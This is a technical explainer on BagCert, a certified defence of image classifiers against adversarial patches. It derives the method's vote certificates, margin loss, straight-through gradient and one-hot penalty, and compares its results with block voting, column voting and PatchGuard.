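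Under Condition 3.2, all the captured votes go to one rival at a time. This is the right worst case for a classifier that returns one answer, because a single rival is enough to beat the correct class, but it is too pessimistic for a classifier that returns its top *k* classes. In another example from Zhou and colleagues (2025), "panda" has nine votes, "dog" and "cat" have four each, and a patch captures three of the panda votes. "Panda" is left with six. Either rival could reach seven, but lifting both to six would take four extra votes, and the attacker has only three. "Panda" therefore stays in the top two, although comparing it with each rival separately would not rule out a drop to third place.

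Even the recount assumes that an attacker can set every vote the patch reaches. In Metzen and Yatsura's attacks, patches usually flipped the votes in the middle of the affected region, but votes near its edge were much harder to flip because a receptive field there includes only a thin strip of the patch. So some images without a certificate are probably safe. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval bounds on the region scores could tighten the certificate, but this would require extra passes through the network.

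### Checking every rectangle quickly

For 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, Condition 3.2 involves 784 locations and nine rivals, or 7,056 sums. Adding up each one from scratch would repeat most of the work, since neighbouring regions overlap almost completely. A summed-area table avoids this. For a given rival, let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the sum of δ over all locations in rows 1 to *i* and columns 1 to *j*, with *T* = 0 if *i* or *j* is 0. The sum over the rectangle from row *a* + 1 to row *b* and from column *e* + 1 to column *f* is then

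*T*(*b*, *f*) − *T*(*a*, *f*) − *T*(*b*, *e*) + *T*(*a*, *e*).

The first subtraction removes everything above the rectangle, and the second removes everything to its left. Both remove the corner above and to the left, so the last term adds it back. Each sum needs only four table entries, whatever the rectangle's size. Subtracting this sum from the total lead gives the lead outside *R*(*l*). Metzen and Yatsura found no noticeable increase in certification time compared with Condition 3.3.

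This shortcut requires rectangular affected regions, which a rectangular patch produces in a convolutional network with ordinary square windows. For irregular shapes and very many possible locations, the recount can be too slow, and Condition 3.3 is the practical choice. Metzen and Yatsura also derive BagCert's training loss from Condition 3.3, because it compares the vote lead with a single number.

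## How is a margin loss derived from a vote certificate?

Condition 3.3 certifies an image if the correct class leads every rival by more than 2*R*_max votes, where *R*_max is the largest number of output locations that an allowed patch can affect. Metzen and Yatsura derive a training loss from this rule. Below, *a* stands for *R*_max, *N* is the number of output locations (32 × 32 = 1,024 on CIFAR-10), and *V* is the correct class's vote lead over its strongest rival, which is negative if the classifier is wrong.

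### From one patch size to a range of sizes

For a known patch size, the literal loss is

1 if *V* ≤ 2*a*, and 0 if *V* > 2*a*.

Its average over the training images is the share of images without a certificate, which has no usable slope. Metzen and Yatsura also object that a defender would have to choose *a*, and therefore which patches to defend against, before training. They want one network that can certify images against patches of many sizes.

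They therefore treat *a* as unknown and assume that every value from 0 to *R* is equally likely, where *R* is the largest affected region they want to cover. The new loss is the average of the 0-1 loss over this range. For a given lead *V*, the image fails the condition at every *a* from *V*/2 upwards and passes it at every smaller value. If *V* lies between 0 and 2*R*, the failing values form an interval of length *R* − *V*/2. Dividing by *R* gives an average loss of

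1 − *V*/(2*R*).

If *V* is larger than 2*R*, the image passes at every *a* up to *R*, and the average is 0. A single formula covers both cases:

1 − min(*V*, 2*R*)/(2*R*).

Suppose *R* = 256 and the correct class leads by 300 votes. The image passes for every *a* below 150, which is 59% of the range, so the loss is 1 − 300/512, or about 0.41. In a network with a 7-by-7 receptive field, a 6-by-6 patch affects at most 12 × 12 = 144 locations, so the image is certified against that patch. A 7-by-7 patch can affect 169 locations, and a lead of 300 is too small for that.

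Each additional vote of lead lowers the loss by 1/512 until the lead reaches 512. The averaging replaces a single jump in the loss with a steady decrease, because each extra vote extends the certificate to slightly larger affected regions.

The derivation applies only when the class score is the sum of the region scores. Yatsura (2024) repeats it with the same uniform distribution in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks*.

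### The same loss written as a hinge

The lead as a fraction of all locations is *m* = *V*/*N*, and the training margin is *M* = 2*R*/*N*. Multiplying the averaged loss by *M* gives

*M* − min(*m*, *M*).

If *m* is below *M*, this equals *M* − *m*. Otherwise it is zero. It is therefore the same function as

max(0, *M* − *m*),

which is Crammer and Singer's hinge loss with target *M*. Metzen and Yatsura leave out the constant *M* and minimise −min(*m*, *M*). A constant has no effect on the gradient, so both versions train the network in the same way. For the lead of 300 votes, *m* is 0.293 and *M* is 0.5. The hinge loss is 0.207, and the version without the constant is −0.293.

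The paper calls the result a margin loss but does not write it as a hinge. *Device and Method for Classifying Images and Accessing the Robustness* (2023), a patent application that describes the same voting method, gives the hinge formula and lists cross-entropy as an alternative. Cross-entropy can be used because the certificate is valid for any network weights. The European application dates from September 2020, according to Global Patent Index's *Device and Method for Classifying Images and Accessing the Robustness* (2022), so the two descriptions of the loss are probably about the same age.

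Because the scores are counts of votes, the network cannot lower this loss just by scaling up its outputs. Doubling the outputs doesn't change their signs, and therefore doesn't change the votes.

### Misclassified images

The formula gives the exact average only for images that the network classifies correctly or leaves tied. If *V* is negative, the image fails the condition at every *a*, because no affected region has a negative size. The true average is then 1, but 1 − min(*V*, 2*R*)/(2*R*) is larger than 1 and grows as the network misclassifies the image by a wider margin. The discrepancy comes from the last step of the paper's derivation, which replaces the length of the passing interval with min(*V*/2, *R*), even though that length is zero when *V* is negative.

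The exact average for all values of *V* is

min(1, max(0, 1 − *V*/(2*R*))),

which is the ramp loss with ρ = *M*. BagCert's loss continues the sloping part of the ramp in a straight line for wrong answers. Metzen and Yatsura don't mention this difference, and they describe the loss as one that "directly optimizes for certified accuracy" against uniformly distributed patch sizes. More precisely, it is a surrogate that agrees with that average on correctly classified images.

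The straight line has a gradient for wrong answers, where the ramp has none. It also keeps the hinge loss's guarantee that a low average loss implies many certificates. For example, with *M* = 0.5 and a receptive field 7 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch affects at most 121 locations. An image that fails Condition 3.3 has a lead of at most 242 votes, or 0.236 of all locations, so its hinge loss is at least 0.264. If the average hinge loss over a set of images is 0.1, at most 38% of them can fail, so at least 62% have certificates.

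A single bad image also cannot dominate training as it can with unbounded scores. The lead is never below −*N* votes, so the hinge loss never exceeds *M* + 1. With *M* = 0.5, the worst mistake has three times the loss of a tie.

### Other assumptions about patch size

Metzen and Yatsura suggest other distributions as future work, particularly for a defender who knows which patch sizes and shapes are likely. The calculation is almost the same. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that *a* is below *t*. An image with lead *V* fails whenever *a* is at least *V*/2, so its average loss is

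1 − *F*(*V*/2).

The slope of this loss at any positive lead depends on how probable affected regions of size *V*/2 are. A uniform distribution has constant density, so BagCert's loss is a straight line. If one patch size has all the probability, the formula reduces to the original 0-1 loss with its single jump. For negative leads, the average is 1 under every distribution, so a defender who picks a different distribution still has to decide how to extend the loss to misclassified images.

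The uniform distribution is over the number of affected locations, not the patch width, so large patches get more weight. With a 7-by-7 receptive field, a patch *n* pixels wide affects up to (*n* + 6)² locations. Going from a 1-by-1 patch to a 2-by-2 patch adds 15 locations (from 49 to 64), while going from 9-by-9 to 10-by-10 adds 31 (from 225 to 256). BagCert's loss therefore rewards the second improvement about twice as much as the first, whereas a uniform distribution over patch widths would reward both equally.

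The range from 0 to *R* also includes sizes that no patch produces. Even a single pixel, if it is away from the image border, can affect 49 locations, so with *R* = 256 about a fifth of the range is too small for any such patch. Leads of up to 98 votes therefore lower the loss without certifying the prediction against a one-pixel patch at an arbitrary position. This is useful early in training, when most leads are small.

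The table compares three versions of the loss for *R* = 256. The last column averages the 0-1 loss over ten square patches, from 1-by-1 to 10-by-10, with equal weight for each.

| Lead in votes | Exact average, uniform in affected locations | BagCert's formula | Exact average, uniform in patch width |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
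| 400 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For correctly classified images, the columns have similar values, so the choice between affected locations and patch width probably matters little in this setting. BagCert's treatment of wrong answers makes a much larger difference. In the row for 512 votes, BagCert's loss is zero, but Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 2*a*, so an image with a lead of exactly 512 votes narrowly misses certification against a 10-by-10 patch.

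A defender who expects mostly small patches could choose a distribution with more weight near zero. The loss would then be steep for small leads and nearly flat for large ones, so training would concentrate on images the network gets only narrowly right. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing has a similar effect in Lipschitz networks. BagCert's published experiments do not show that this would help against patches.

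### Which patches does a training margin cover?

Metzen and Yatsura interpret *M* as twice the largest patch size they want to certify against, measured in output locations as a share of the map. Multiplying *M* by *N*/2 gives *R*. The patch size in pixels is the side length of the largest square of locations that fits into *R*, minus the margin that the receptive field adds around a patch.

For *M* = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, *R* is 256, or 16 × 16 locations. A 7-by-7 receptive field adds three locations on each side, so the largest patch is 16 − 6 = 10 pixels wide. For the other three values of *M* that Metzen and Yatsura tried, *R* is not a square number, so its square root has to be rounded down. The largest square that fits is 11 by 11 for *R* = 128, 19 by 19 for *R* = 384 and 22 by 22 for *R* = 512.

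| *M* | Lead at which the loss reaches zero | *R* | Largest patch, receptive field 5 | Receptive field 7 | Receptive field 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 votes | 128 | 7 × 7 | 5 × 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 512 votes | 256 | 12 × 12 | 10 × 10 | 4 × 4 |
| 0.75 | 768 votes | 384 | 15 × 15 | 13 × 13 | 7 × 7 |
| 1 | 1,024 votes | 512 | 18 × 18 | 16 × 16 | 10 × 10 |

The paper doesn't make this conversion, but it helps in interpreting the experiments, which certify mainly against 5-by-5 patches. With a receptive field of 7, even the smallest *M* barely covers these patches, because the certificate requires a lead of more than 242 votes and the loss stops rewarding a larger lead at 256. With a receptive field of 13, a 5-by-5 patch affects 17 × 17 = 289 locations, so Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 578, but at *M* = 0.5 the loss is already zero at 512. Two networks trained with the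 same *M* but different receptive fields are therefore trained to resist different patch sizes.

The vote lead at which the loss reaches zero also depends on the map size. BagCert's ImageNet network has 56 × 56 = 3,136 locations, and Metzen and Yatsura trained it with *M* = 0.25, so the loss reaches zero at a lead of 784 votes. The 32-pixel-wide patch they tested affects at most 144 locations when the receptive field is 17 pixels wide, so Condition 3.3 requires a lead of only 289 votes. A lead of 784 would be enough for patches up to 60 pixels wide, which cover about 7% of the image instead of 2%. The same value of *M* is barely sufficient for the main CIFAR-10 test but much larger than needed for the ImageNet one.

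An image stops influencing training once its lead reaches *M*, but its lead can still grow. The network uses the same weights for all images, so changes that help one image often increase the lead on others that have already reached *M*. Metzen and Yatsura report that the network with *M* = 0.5 and a receptive field of 7 can certify a non-trivial share of images against patches up to 10 by 10 pixels, which matches the conversion above.

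At *M* = 1 the loss is 1 − *m*, because no lead can exceed the number of locations. It reaches zero only if every location votes for the correct class and none votes for the strongest rival. Until then, the gradient with respect to the lead is the same for an image with a lead of 900 votes as for one with a lead of 10. Training therefore maximises the average lead and no longer favours images that lack a certificate. Metzen and Yatsura also use this version of the loss to attack their networks, adjusting the patch to increase it. With *M* = 1, the gradient they follow is nonzero even on images with large leads.

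### Where the votes are

Metzen and Yatsura train with a loss based on Condition 3.3 but usually certify with the recount in Condition 3.2. The loss depends only on the total lead, while the recount also depends on where that lead comes from.

Suppose the correct class leads by 230 votes in each of two images, and a 5-by-5 patch can affect 121 locations. In the first image, 121 votes of the lead come from one 11-by-11 square where every location votes for the correct class and not for the rival. A patch in the middle of the square can affect all of these locations, and the lead elsewhere is only 109. Condition 3.2 requires more than 121, so the image gets no certificate. In the second image, the lead is spread evenly over the map, and each region a patch can affect contributes only about 27 votes to it. The lead elsewhere is about 203, so this image gets a certificate. BagCert's loss, in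 hinge form with *M* = 0.5, is 0.275 for both images, and it has no term that would spread out the votes in the first.

A loss based on Condition 3.2 could use the lead outside the most damaging region for each image. Summed-area tables would make it quick to compute, and its gradient would favour votes in other parts of the image. But the defender would have to specify the possible patches before training, which Metzen and Yatsura wanted to avoid. They don't test such a loss, so it is unclear how many more images it would certify.

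### A gradient through the step function

Although the averaged loss has a slope with respect to the lead, the lead still has none with respect to the weights. Let *z* be a number the network computes for a location and class before the final step. The vote is 1 if *z* ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at *z* = 0, where it is infinite.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared four ways to train networks with units that output 0 or 1 at random, for example to switch off parts of a large network and save computation. In one of these methods, the straight-through estimator, the network makes the hard decision as usual when it computes its output. The gradient calculation then skips the decision and copies the gradient at the unit's output directly to its input.

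Metzen and Yatsura use a variant of this method. When the network computes its votes and the loss, it applies the step function. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the step's derivative with that of the logistic sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

*s*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), with derivative *s*(*z*)(1 − *s*(*z*)).

The derivative is 0.25 at *z* = 0, about 0.105 at *z* = ±2, and about 0.007 at *z* = ±5, so votes close to changing receive the largest gradients. The replacement is used only in training. Certification uses the real 0-or-1 votes, so an inaccurate gradient can produce a worse network but not a false certificate.

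BagCert's voting threshold is always zero, while Levine and Feizi have to choose theirs. Metzen and Yatsura point out that end-to-end training makes a tuned threshold unnecessary because the network can shift its own outputs.

A straight-through gradient is not the true gradient of the loss. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the method to fit simulations of random discrete events. It argues, with experimental support, that optimisation only needs a gradient that points in a useful downhill direction. But the choice of smooth curve can matter a great deal. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) found that in networks with random binary units, the slope has to match the distribution of the randomness, and a popular mismatched alternative gave much less accurate gradients.

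BagCert's votes are not random, so there is no such distribution to match. The sigmoid still has a natural justification, though Metzen and Yatsura don't give it. If logistic noise were added to *z*, the vote would be 1 with probability *s*(*z*), and the derivative of its expected value would be *s*(*z*)(1 − *s*(*z*)). The lead over a given rival is a sum of votes for one class minus a sum for another, so BagCert's substitute gradient is the exact gradient of the expected lead over that rival in a network with noisy votes.

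Bengio and colleagues also derive an unbiased estimator for random units. For each unit, it multiplies the total loss by the unit's output minus its probability of being 1. BagCert has 10,240 votes for a CIFAR-10 image, ten at each location, and the estimator would use the same total loss for all of them. The effect of a single vote would probably be hard to detect among the random changes in the others.

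Metzen and Yatsura tested whether the step function was necessary. They trained five networks with the step function, five with a sigmoid, which gives region scores between 0 and 1, and five with a softmax, which also forces the scores at each location to add up to 1. All five step-function networks reached high clean and certified accuracy. The softmax networks also trained reliably but did worse. Metzen and Yatsura attribute this to the fixed sum, because a small, ambiguous part of an image may fit several classes or none. One sigmoid network nearly matched the step-function networks, but the other four became unstable early in training and ended at chance accuracy.

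The sigmoid's failure is surprising because, for the same weights, the sigmoid and straight-through versions have the same gradient unless they disagree about which rival is strongest or whether the lead has reached *M*. The difference in stability must come from those two decisions, which the straight-through version bases on actual votes. Metzen and Yatsura don't investigate this, and they note that more tuning might make the sigmoid work. The experiment had only five runs of each version, but it supports the straight-through version as the more dependable choice.

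### One update, vote by vote

Suppose an image of a cat gets 500 votes for "cat", 200 for "dog" and 150 for "deer", with fewer for every other class, and *M* = 0.5. The lead is 300 votes, below the target of 512, so the image contributes to training. The loss falls by 1/1,024 for each additional "cat" vote and rises by the same amount for each additional "dog" vote. The votes for "deer" have no effect because "deer" is not the strongest rival.

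The gradient for each output *z* is this amount times the sigmoid's slope at *z*. For simplicity, we assume an update can move each output separately by four times that slope, up for "cat" and down for "dog". The table shows how five of the 10,240 outputs change.

| Part of the image | Class | Output before | Vote before | Sigmoid slope | Output after | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | Cat | 3.0 | 1 | 0.045 | 3.18 | 1 |
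| Edge of the fur | Cat | −0.5 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Edge of the fur | Dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.248 | −0.79 | 0 |
| Edge of the fur | Deer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.248 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Grass | Dog | −4.0 | 0 | 0.018 | −4.07 | 0 |

At the edge of the fur, "cat" gains a vote and "dog" loses one. If no other votes change, the lead rises from 300 to 302 and the hinge loss falls from 0.207 to 0.205. The outputs for the ear and the grass barely change because those votes are already right and far from flipping. The wrong vote for "deer" remains until "deer" becomes the strongest rival or a change in the weights happens to remove it.

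A real update changes weights that all locations share, so it cannot adjust the edge of the fur alone. It also increases the "cat" output for the grass, because a "cat" vote at any location in the picture lowers the loss. This is one reason to set *M* below 1. At *M* = 0.5, training can leave the grass without a clear vote once enough other locations vote for the right class.

The update requires all of an image's votes at once, because the lead determines whether there is any gradient and the vote totals determine which rival receives it. Collecting them all is practical because BagCert runs its network only once per image. Metzen and Yatsura note that their method would also work with a separate run for each ablation, but training would require far more computation.

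### The one-hot penalty

On tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet, Metzen and Yatsura found that training with the margin loss alone could converge too early to a useless solution, in which the votes were almost the same for all locations and classes. No class then had a lead, so no image could get a certificate.

They don't explain the collapse, but a likely reason is that the hinge loss favours ties when every class has a probability below one half. If the top class is correct with probability *p* and leads its tied rivals by *g*, which is at most *M*, the expected hinge loss is

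*M* + (1 − 2*p*)*g*.

An untrained network with a thousand classes classifies about one image in a thousand correctly, so it can lower its loss quickly by reducing all leads to zero. On CIFAR-10, a network also starts with *p* below one half, at about 0.1, but it presumably learns soon enough to raise *p* above one half for many images. The sigmoid slope can make it harder to recover from a collapse, because the gradients almost vanish when all outputs are strongly negative.

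Metzen and Yatsura prevent the collapse with an extra term, the one-hot penalty. Let *S*₁ be the share of locations that vote for the class with the most votes, and *S*₂ the share for the runner-up, whichever classes these are. The total loss is

−min(*m*, *M*) + σ(*S*₂ − *S*₁),

where σ sets the strength of the penalty. The term *S*₂ − *S*₁ is 0 for a tie and reaches its minimum of −1 only if every location votes for the same class and for no other. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it favours a clear answer even if the answer is wrong. Metzen and Yatsura use σ = 1 on ImageNet and σ = 0, meaning no penalty, on CIFAR-10.

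In the calculation above, the penalty changes the expected loss to *M* + (1 − 2*p* − σ)*g*, so a lead lowers the loss whenever σ is larger than 1 − 2*p*. This means σ must exceed 0.2 for a blurred image whose most likely class has a probability of 40%, and 0.998 for a network that guesses among a thousand classes. The smallest value at which a lead lowers the loss for every probability above zero is 1. The paper gives no reason for choosing 1, so this may be a coincidence.

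At σ = 1, the formula also has side effects that Metzen and Yatsura don't mention. On correctly classified images, the penalty keeps falling as the lead grows, even after the margin loss has reached its target. Each unit of lead lowers the total loss by 2 below *M* and by 1 above *M*, so an image that has reached the training margin still influences training on ImageNet, though less than before.

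The other side effect is that an image has no gradient while the correct class is in second place, just as under the exact average over patch sizes. Suppose "basset" gets 30% of the votes on a photograph of a beagle, and "beagle" comes second with 20%. The margin loss contributes 0.10 and the penalty contributes −0.10, so the total is zero. If "beagle" rises to 29%, the terms shrink to 0.01 and −0.01, which still add to zero. If the correct class is in third place or lower, the total loss is *S*₂ minus the correct class's share, so training does help it catch up with the runner-up. A slightly smaller σ would restore some gradient for near misses, but it would again favour ties where the network is very unsure.

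A different loss might avoid ties without a penalty. Summing the hinge over all rivals instead of using only the strongest would not be enough in theory, because Zhong proves a negative result for that version too. The guarantees do hold if the sum uses a squared hinge or an exponential. With either change, however, the loss on a correctly classified image would no longer equal the share of patch sizes for which the image lacks a certificate, which is the property that motivated BagCert's loss.

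## What did BagCert achieve, and how much of it is due to the loss?

Metzen and Yatsura tested BagCert on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 86% and certified 60% of the test images against 5-by-5 patches. Interval bounds had certified 30.3% against the same patches, and column voting had certified 57.6%. But BagCert differs from those defences in its network, its certificate and its loss, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much the loss contributed.

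### Networks and main results

The CIFAR-10 networks have one layer with 3-by-3 windows, followed by eight residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. The receptive field widens with the number of blocks that use 3-by-3 windows, from 5 pixels with one such block to 13 pixels with five. Metzen and Yatsura tried widths of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 pixels and training margins *M* of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Training took 350 passes through the training set, with random flips and shifts of the images. The best network had a receptive field of 7 pixels and *M* = 0.5.

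The ImageNet experiments used receptive fields of 17, 25 and 29 pixels, all with *M* = 0.25 and the one-hot penalty. The patches were 32 pixels wide and covered about 2% of each 224 by 224 pixel image. With a receptive field of 17, the network certified 18.9% of images by Condition 3.3, which uses only the total vote lead, and 22.9% by Condition 3.2, which recounts the votes for every patch location. Column voting had certified 13.9% against patches of the same relative size. Column voting's rule is essentially Condition 3.3, so of the nine percentage points gained, five came from better votes or a more favourable vote layout and four from the recount.

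BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 39.0 seconds on one GPU with the smallest receptive field and 48.5 seconds with the largest, compared with 788 seconds for block voting. The paper's text gives 43.2 seconds for the best network, but the table in Metzen and Yatsura's conference slides lists 40.6 seconds for a receptive field of 7 and 43.2 seconds for a receptive field of 9. Column voting was faster than BagCert, at 28 seconds, because it needs only 32 runs of a much smaller network.

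The difference is larger on ImageNet. BagCert certified 50,000 images in about seven minutes, or 8 milliseconds per image. Levine and Feizi report 2.5 GPU-seconds per image for column voting, about 300 times as long, although they used a different GPU model and larger images.

The loss does not contribute to this speed, because a network with small receptive fields produces all its votes in one run regardless of the loss used to train it.

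### One network, many patch sizes and shapes

The best CIFAR-10 network also did well against patches of other sizes without retraining. Metzen and Yatsura report that it was close to their best network at every size tested, and that it still certified a non-trivial share of images against 10-by-10-pixel patches. Against 2-by-2 and 5-by-5 patches, BagCert certified more images than interval bounds, block voting and two other defences with small receptive fields.

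This fits the derivation of the loss, which averages over a range of patch sizes. But Levine and Feizi had obtained a similar result with ordinary training, using a loss that did not depend on patch size. They found that the best column width hardly depended on the patch size, and that column voting kept a high certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 even against 9-by-9 patches. They too concluded that one trained model could defend against a broad class of patches.

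Metzen and Yatsura also tested rectangular patches of 24 pixels. The same network certified at least 40% of images for every shape, including the wide, short patches for which column voting certifies almost no images. The table shows the largest share of votes each patch can reach. Condition 3.3 requires the correct class to lead by more than twice this share.

| Patch, width × height | BagCert, receptive field 7 | Blocks 12 pixels wide | Columns 4 pixels wide |
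|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 20.5% | 37.5% | 84.4% |
| 12 × 2 | 14.1% | 29.2% | 46.9% |
| 6 × 4 | 11.7% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| 1 × 24 | 20.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Column voting needs a lead of about 94% of all votes against a 12-by-2 patch, and votes based on such narrow columns rarely produce one that large. Against a tall, thin patch, it needs the smallest lead of the three. BagCert's numbers vary much less across shapes because its receptive fields are square. The same is true of block voting, whose voters had ordinary training, so the stability comes from the layout of the votes rather than the loss.

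Metzen and Yatsura's slides end with a comparison that agrees with this reading. It shows BagCert as having both efficient certification and robustness against non-square patches, neither of which requires a margin loss. Block voting lacks efficient certification, and column voting lacks robustness against non-square patches.

### What changing *M* did

Metzen and Yatsura varied only one part of the loss, the training margin *M*, while keeping the network fixed. On CIFAR-10, a smaller *M* generally gave higher clean accuracy, probably because images stop influencing training once their correct class has a modest lead, which leaves more of the network's capacity for images that it still gets wrong. The offset in the loss of a Lipschitz network had a similar effect.

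The best value of *M* against 5-by-5 patches is larger than seems necessary for the certificate. With a receptive field of 7, *M* = 0.25 is just enough for Condition 3.3, yet Metzen and Yatsura name the network with *M* = 0.5 as their strongest. They don't discuss why. One possible explanation is that leads tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, so the network has to be trained to exceed the required lead in order to reach it at test time. If so, reading *M* as twice the largest patch to certify against is only a rough guide to setting it.

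These runs show that the loss can move a network along the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Every run used the same type of loss, so they can't show whether it reaches a better trade-off than another loss would. On ImageNet, *M* and the strength of the penalty never changed, so the published results contain no information about the effect of the loss.

The test of step, softmax and sigmoid outputs also doesn't compare the loss with an alternative, because all fifteen networks had the same loss. It does show that the loss isn't sufficient for good results, since the wrong output function can ruin them. Metzen and Yatsura stopped these runs after 75 passes instead of 350 and compared them on validation images, so the accuracies are slightly lower than the main results.

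### Accuracy under attack

Metzen and Yatsura also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks. Trying all 784 locations for each image would have taken too long, so they used the vote map to choose the location and rival class for which the correct class had the smallest lead outside the affected region. Then they adjusted a 5-by-5 patch there in 100 gradient steps.

Across the networks, accuracy under attack was closely related to clean accuracy but not to certified accuracy. The best receptive field size for accuracy under attack also seemed slightly larger than the best size for certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that this is because larger receptive fields produce more hard-to-flip votes near the edge of the affected region. A defender who picks the network with the highest certified accuracy may therefore miss one that is harder to fool in practice.

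The same could apply to the choice of *M*. Smaller values generally gave higher clean accuracy, so they probably gave higher accuracy under this attack, even where they produced fewer certificates.

However, a weak attack would produce the same pattern. If most patches fail, accuracy under attack stays close to clean accuracy, so the two rise and fall together. This attack may have been too weak. It tried one location per image, while Levine and Feizi attacked column voting from 80 random starts with 150 steps each. Rao and colleagues' experiment also showed that 100 steps can be far too few. And as Metzen and Yatsura acknowledge, the worst location according to the certificate is not necessarily the worst for a real patch.

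### The same frontier with ordinary training

The most direct way to measure the effect of the loss would be to train BagCert's network with cross-entropy, but Metzen and Yatsura report no such run. The next best evidence is a comparison with block voting. Block voting also counts 1,024 local votes on CIFAR-10 and uses the same rule as Condition 3.3, but it trains its voters one at a time with an ordinary classification loss.

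When Metzen and Yatsura certified their CIFAR-10 networks by Condition 3.3, the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy were close to those of block voting. They call this "somewhat surprising", because the networks and the training are so different, and suggest that both methods may be near the best results possible under that condition. Another possible explanation is that the loss has little effect on accuracy, but the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

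Levine and Feizi's block-voting results complicate both explanations. Block voting does best with blocks 12 pixels wide, but they also tested blocks 7 pixels wide, the same width as the receptive field of BagCert's best network. At that width, a 5-by-5 patch can affect 121 votes in either defence, so both need the same lead to certify a prediction.

| Defence | Pixels per vote | Lead needed, of 1,024 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified by total lead | Certified by recount |
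|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block voting | 7 × 7 | 242 | 72.0% | 47.4% | not reported |
| Block voting | 12 × 12 | 512 | 86.7% | 55.7% | not reported |
| BagCert, *M* = 0.5 | 7 × 7 | 242 | 86% | about 57% | 60% |

The 57% figure is an estimate, equal to the recount minus the typical gain of three points. The block-voting figures were measured on 5,000 validation images with a voting threshold of 0.3, while BagCert's were measured on the 10,000 test images.

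With 7-by-7 views, BagCert's clean accuracy is 14 points higher than block voting's, and its certified accuracy is about 10 points higher. Something in BagCert clearly produces better votes from the same number of pixels. Block voting makes up for this with larger blocks, which contain more of the object but need more than twice the lead in votes. The two methods therefore end up with nearly the same results, but this doesn't rule out that BagCert's training is better.

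But the loss is only one possible cause of the 14-point difference. BagCert's network has 38 million weights, while the block-voting network has 11 million. BagCert also trains on every location of every image in each pass, whereas Levine and Feizi train the block-voting network on one randomly placed block per image, so over the same 350 passes it trains on about a thousandth as many local views. The optimisers differ too, and BagCert uses shake-shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel paths in the network to prevent it from memorising the training images. All of these features of BagCert could also be used with cross-entropy.

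At their best settings, the two methods differ by only about one point under the same certificate. With test sets of this size, the choice of images alone could produce a difference that large. The comparison of 60% with 55.7% isn't evidence for the loss either, because only BagCert's figure uses the recount in Condition 3.2. That condition is valid for any set of 0-or-1 votes with known affected regions, so it would probably raise block voting's figure too.

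BagCert has a larger lead over the two other defences with small receptive fields. Metzen and Yatsura report that it clearly outperforms Clipped BagNet, which limits how large each local score can become, and a masked BagNet from *PatchGuard* (2020), which leaves suspicious scores out of the total. Both apply these safeguards to the scores of a trained BagNet, an existing architecture similar to BagCert's. This comparison is perhaps the best published evidence for training with the certificate in mind, but it is weak evidence for the margin loss because the baseline figures come from the original papers and the networks, receptive fields and certificates all differ.

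*PatchGuard* contains a better-controlled test of a related idea. It trains a BagNet conventionally, then for another 20 passes with a mask hiding the region that has the most evidence for the correct class. The mask imitates the worst case in *PatchGuard*'s certificate. This extra training significantly increased the number of images the same architecture certified on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. So imitating a certificate during training can help a network with small receptive fields, although some of the gain could come from the extra passes. The method changes which local scores enter the loss and doesn't require a hinge, so if anything, it suggests that a defender could get part of BagCert's benefit with cross-entropy.

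### What the loss does offer

Even if the loss doesn't raise accuracy, the published results support a practical advantage of BagCert's training, which is that it leaves no voting threshold to tune on held-out images. Metzen and Yatsura criticise this tuning step in earlier defences.

Tuning the threshold matters more on some data sets than on others. In the experiments of Levine and Feizi, block voting on CIFAR-10 with 12-pixel blocks certified 55.7% of images with the usual threshold and 56.1% when each block simply voted for its top class. On ImageNet, column voting certified between 12.0% and 14.5% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, on a sample of only 1,000 images. A poor threshold would have made little difference in either case, but on handwritten digits the threshold changed the result by 31 points.

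BagCert also requires a defender to choose settings, namely *M*, the receptive field and, with many classes, the strength of the one-hot penalty. Changing any of them means training a new network, while a voting threshold can be changed in seconds. This is acceptable because a single choice, a receptive field of 7 with *M* = 0.5, worked well for all the patch sizes on CIFAR-10.

### An experiment that would settle it

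A decisive experiment would keep BagCert's network, its 0-or-1 votes, its training data and its schedule, and change only the loss. Three versions would be enough:

- BagCert's margin loss on the vote lead.
- Cross-entropy on the vote totals, which also trains all locations together but has no fixed target.
- Cross-entropy at each location separately, which trains every vote without regard to the others.

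If the margin loss did better than cross-entropy on the totals, the improvement would come from the hinge itself. If those two tied but both did better than separate training, the improvement would come from optimising the total. If all three tied, BagCert's better votes would come from the network and from training on all locations at once.

Cross-entropy on the totals needs a temperature, because otherwise the experiment would compare a tuned margin loss with a badly scaled cross-entropy. BagCert divides each total by the number of locations, so a class's score lies between 0 and 1. With ten classes, even if every location votes only for the correct class, cross-entropy on these scores gives that class a probability of only *e*/(*e* + 9), or 23%. The loss would never fall below 1.46, and training would keep pushing for larger leads on every image, much as BagCert's loss does at *M* = 1.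 Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 solves this. If the correct class leads nine tied classes by half the votes, its probability is then 94%, so the image has little further influence on training.

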